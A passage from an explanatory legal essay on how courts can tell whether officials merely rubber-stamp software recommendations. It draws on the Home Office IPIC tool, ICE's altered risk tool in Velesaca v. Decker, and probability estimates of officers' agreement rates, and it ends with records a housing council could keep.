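Identical reasons across many files are suspicious, but officers may be saving time by reusing sentences in similar cases, which Canadian courts allow. Identical reasons are more telling when the files differ. If 50 applicants sent letters about 50 different dangers and all received the same two lines, the officer probably did not think much about any of the letters.

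A logged time is better evidence than an estimate like Mehrara's. A careful reader needs about three minutes for a two-page letter of 700 words. If the council's system recorded that the officer opened the letter for eight seconds, or never opened it, the court needs almost no other evidence that her mind was closed. A long time proves less, because she may have left the letter open while she was at lunch. An average proves little either way, because an officer who averages four minutes per file may spend one minute on easy files and 20 on hard ones.

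The screen's design may also suggest why officials agree with recommendations. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends action on immigration cases. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of requests. According to these, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

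The Home Office denies that its staff rubber-stamp decisions. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) on one of those requests, the department said it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Acceptance has no effect until someone enters the action in another system. The department also said IPIC only suggests which case to work on next, but Privacy International says the training materials mention deportations and bail conditions. The ICO accepted the department's account and let it withhold the remaining details. Privacy International has since made a formal complaint about the tool's use of personal data.

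If a screen requires officials to give reasons only when they disagree with a recommendation, it encourages them to agree, but it does not show that any particular official agreed without thinking. It may also help the authority treat like cases alike. However, a court will find no recorded reasons for the agreements, which are the decisions that people will challenge.

### The tool that stopped recommending release

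The clearest court finding about a pattern comes from New York. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains people for deportation, has used a risk tool since 2013 to help officers decide whom to detain. At first the tool could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond or referral to a supervisor. ICE appears to have removed the bond recommendation in about 2015 and the release recommendation in about 2017, leaving only detention without bond and referral to a supervisor.

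Detained people sued in 2020, in a case known as *Velesaca v. Decker*. They said that ICE's New York office had stopped making individual decisions and was detaining almost everyone. Their expert used ICE's own data, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Velesaca v. Wolf*, the 2020 opinion in the same case, sets out his figures for people whom the tool itself rated as a low danger and unlikely to abscond:

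| Outcome for low-risk people | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

ICE admitted that a blanket policy would be unlawful but denied having one, and a senior official swore that officers still considered each person's circumstances. Judge Hellerstein did not believe the denial, writing that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". ICE pointed out that most of the people it arrested had convictions or pending charges, but it did not claim that this proportion had changed sharply in 2017, so that proportion could not explain the sudden fall in releases. The judge ordered the office to stop applying stricter practices than it had used before June 2017. This was a preliminary ruling,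 so he found only that the detainees were likely to prove their case.

Before-and-after figures avoid much of the difficulty with *Morgan*. Nobody had to ask an officer what he was thinking when he detained a particular person. The earlier figures also gave the judge a baseline, since the same office, applying the same law, had once released or offered bond to nearly half of the low-risk group.

Frequent overrides do not by themselves show that officers have open minds. ICE argued that its officers were departing from the tool's recommendations more often than before, but the judge replied that this did not explain the rise in detention. Officers who override a tool only when it recommends release are no more open to argument than officers who never override it. A court should therefore ask which way the departures went as well as how many there were.

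After the detainees won their case, their lawyers told the court in December 2020 that ICE was still using the same altered tool, according to a brief published by NYCLU (2020), the civil liberties group that represented them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* records settlement talks in 2021. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) reports that lawyers later alleged the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025.

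### How many agreements are too many?

A housing applicant may have no earlier period to compare, perhaps because the council bought the software when it opened the scheme. She would then need another way to estimate how often an attentive officer should depart from a rating. Suppose experienced officers reread 400 files without seeing the ratings and conclude that ten of the ratings should change. An attentive officer should then depart from the rating in about 2.5% of cases, which leaves a 97.5% chance of agreeing with the software in any one case. The officer's chance of agreeing every time is 0.975 raised to the power of the number of cases.

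For 20 cases, the result is about 60%. An officer who has agreed 20 times in a row has done what most attentive officers would do. For 200 cases, it is about 0.6%, which is hard to put down to luck. But the answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Rate at which an attentive officer should depart | No departures in 20 cases | In 100 cases | In 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
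| 2.5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | less than 0.01% |

The council would challenge the assumptions behind these figures. Ten changes in a sample of 400 files are also compatible with a true rate not much above 1%. The officer may have had easier files than her colleagues, particularly if the council sends letters about violence to a specialist. The calculation treats cases as independent, but unusual cases can arrive together, as when a refuge closes, and an officer who was on leave that week might have none. It also assumes that an attentive officer notices every rating that should change. If she would miss half of them, her chance of changing no ratings in 200 cases rises from 0.6% to 8%.

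The way the applicant found the officer also matters. In a department of 100 attentive officers with 200 cases each, there is a 47% chance that at least one made no departures from the recommendations. A lawyer who searches the whole department for the most suspicious record may have found an attentive officer who happened to make none.

The 0.6% is the chance that an attentive officer would produce this record, not the chance that this officer was attentive. Suppose the court takes the presumption in her favour seriously and starts out 99% sure that she was attentive. An officer who never departs from the recommendations is certain to agree 200 times in a row, so the record is about 158 times as likely to come from such an officer as from an attentive one. The odds therefore move from 99 to 1 in her favour to 158 to 99 against her, which makes it about 61% likely that she never departs from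 the recommendations. That would just satisfy the civil standard of proof, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. After 20 agreements, the figure would be below 2%.

A high rate of agreement proves very little without an estimate of how often officers should depart from the software's recommendations. In this example, an attentive housing officer agrees with the software 97.5% of the time and departs from it 2.5% of the time. In a footnote, Judge Hellerstein cited an earlier case in which an American court treated a schedule of fines as binding, partly because the agency claimed to have departed from it in only 8 of more than 300 cases. That is a little under 2.7%, slightly higher than the attentive officer's rate. The inference may have been sound for fines, but the same rate would not be evidence that the housing officer's mind was closed.

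The applicant would do better to look at files where a departure was most likely to be right, such as those with a blank abuse box and a letter. If 30% of those low ratings are wrong, an attentive officer who recognised the errors would have only a 2.8% chance of leaving ten in a row unchanged. A court can therefore learn as much from ten of these files as from about 140 ordinary ones. The council may also find it easier to disclose ten files than several hundred.

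Even a convincing pattern of following the software's recommendations does not show whether the officer refused to consider departing from them or merely trusted the software too much. The pattern is strongest as evidence when combined with something specific to the applicant's file, such as a log showing that the officer confirmed the rating before opening the applicant's letter.

### Records that would show an open mind

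A council that wants to defend its officers needs evidence from the time of the decision, because a statement that an officer signs a year later will be partly reconstruction. It would need to keep:

- the rating as it appeared on the screen, with the version of the software and the time the officer first saw it;
- a log of which documents she opened, when and for how long;
- her provisional view, if the council asks for one before showing the rating;
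- a sentence on the main point in the applicant's favour and why it did or did not change the priority, whether she agreed with the software or not;
- any draft reasons that the software wrote, alongside the version she signed;
- departures by each officer, showing their direction and the kind of case;
- the results of blind rereading and of tests with deliberately wrong ratings;
- targets, instructions about the software, and managers' responses when officers departed from it.

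The last three records concern the department more than the individual officer, and an applicant with a pattern claim would need them. They also show whether the council had given officers a reason to agree with the recommendations. If managers approved every departure from a recommendation within a day, the officer's claim that she felt free to disagree is easier to believe.

Officers may object that this amounts to surveillance, and that they will write less frankly if a court might read every passing thought. The judge in *Mehrara* had a similar concern, that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine officials' notes from each stage of their thinking. The council can meet much of this objection by logging what officers did and recording their final reasons, without keeping rough notes. If officers must write a sentence in every file, some of those sentences will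 be stock ones, so the council should require a sentence only where the applicant has submitted something that the software did not process.

These records would not be much use to a court if the council deleted them too soon. In its reply to the original information request, the Home Office said that it checks a random sample of IPIC's data and rules once a year, but that check cannot recover what an officer saw on screen months earlier. If the council deleted its records every night, as the Canadian department did, most applicants would not have read their decision before the records were gone. People in England normally have up to three months to apply for judicial review, and the case may take many more. The council should keep the records for at least those three months, and until the end of any case that someone brings.
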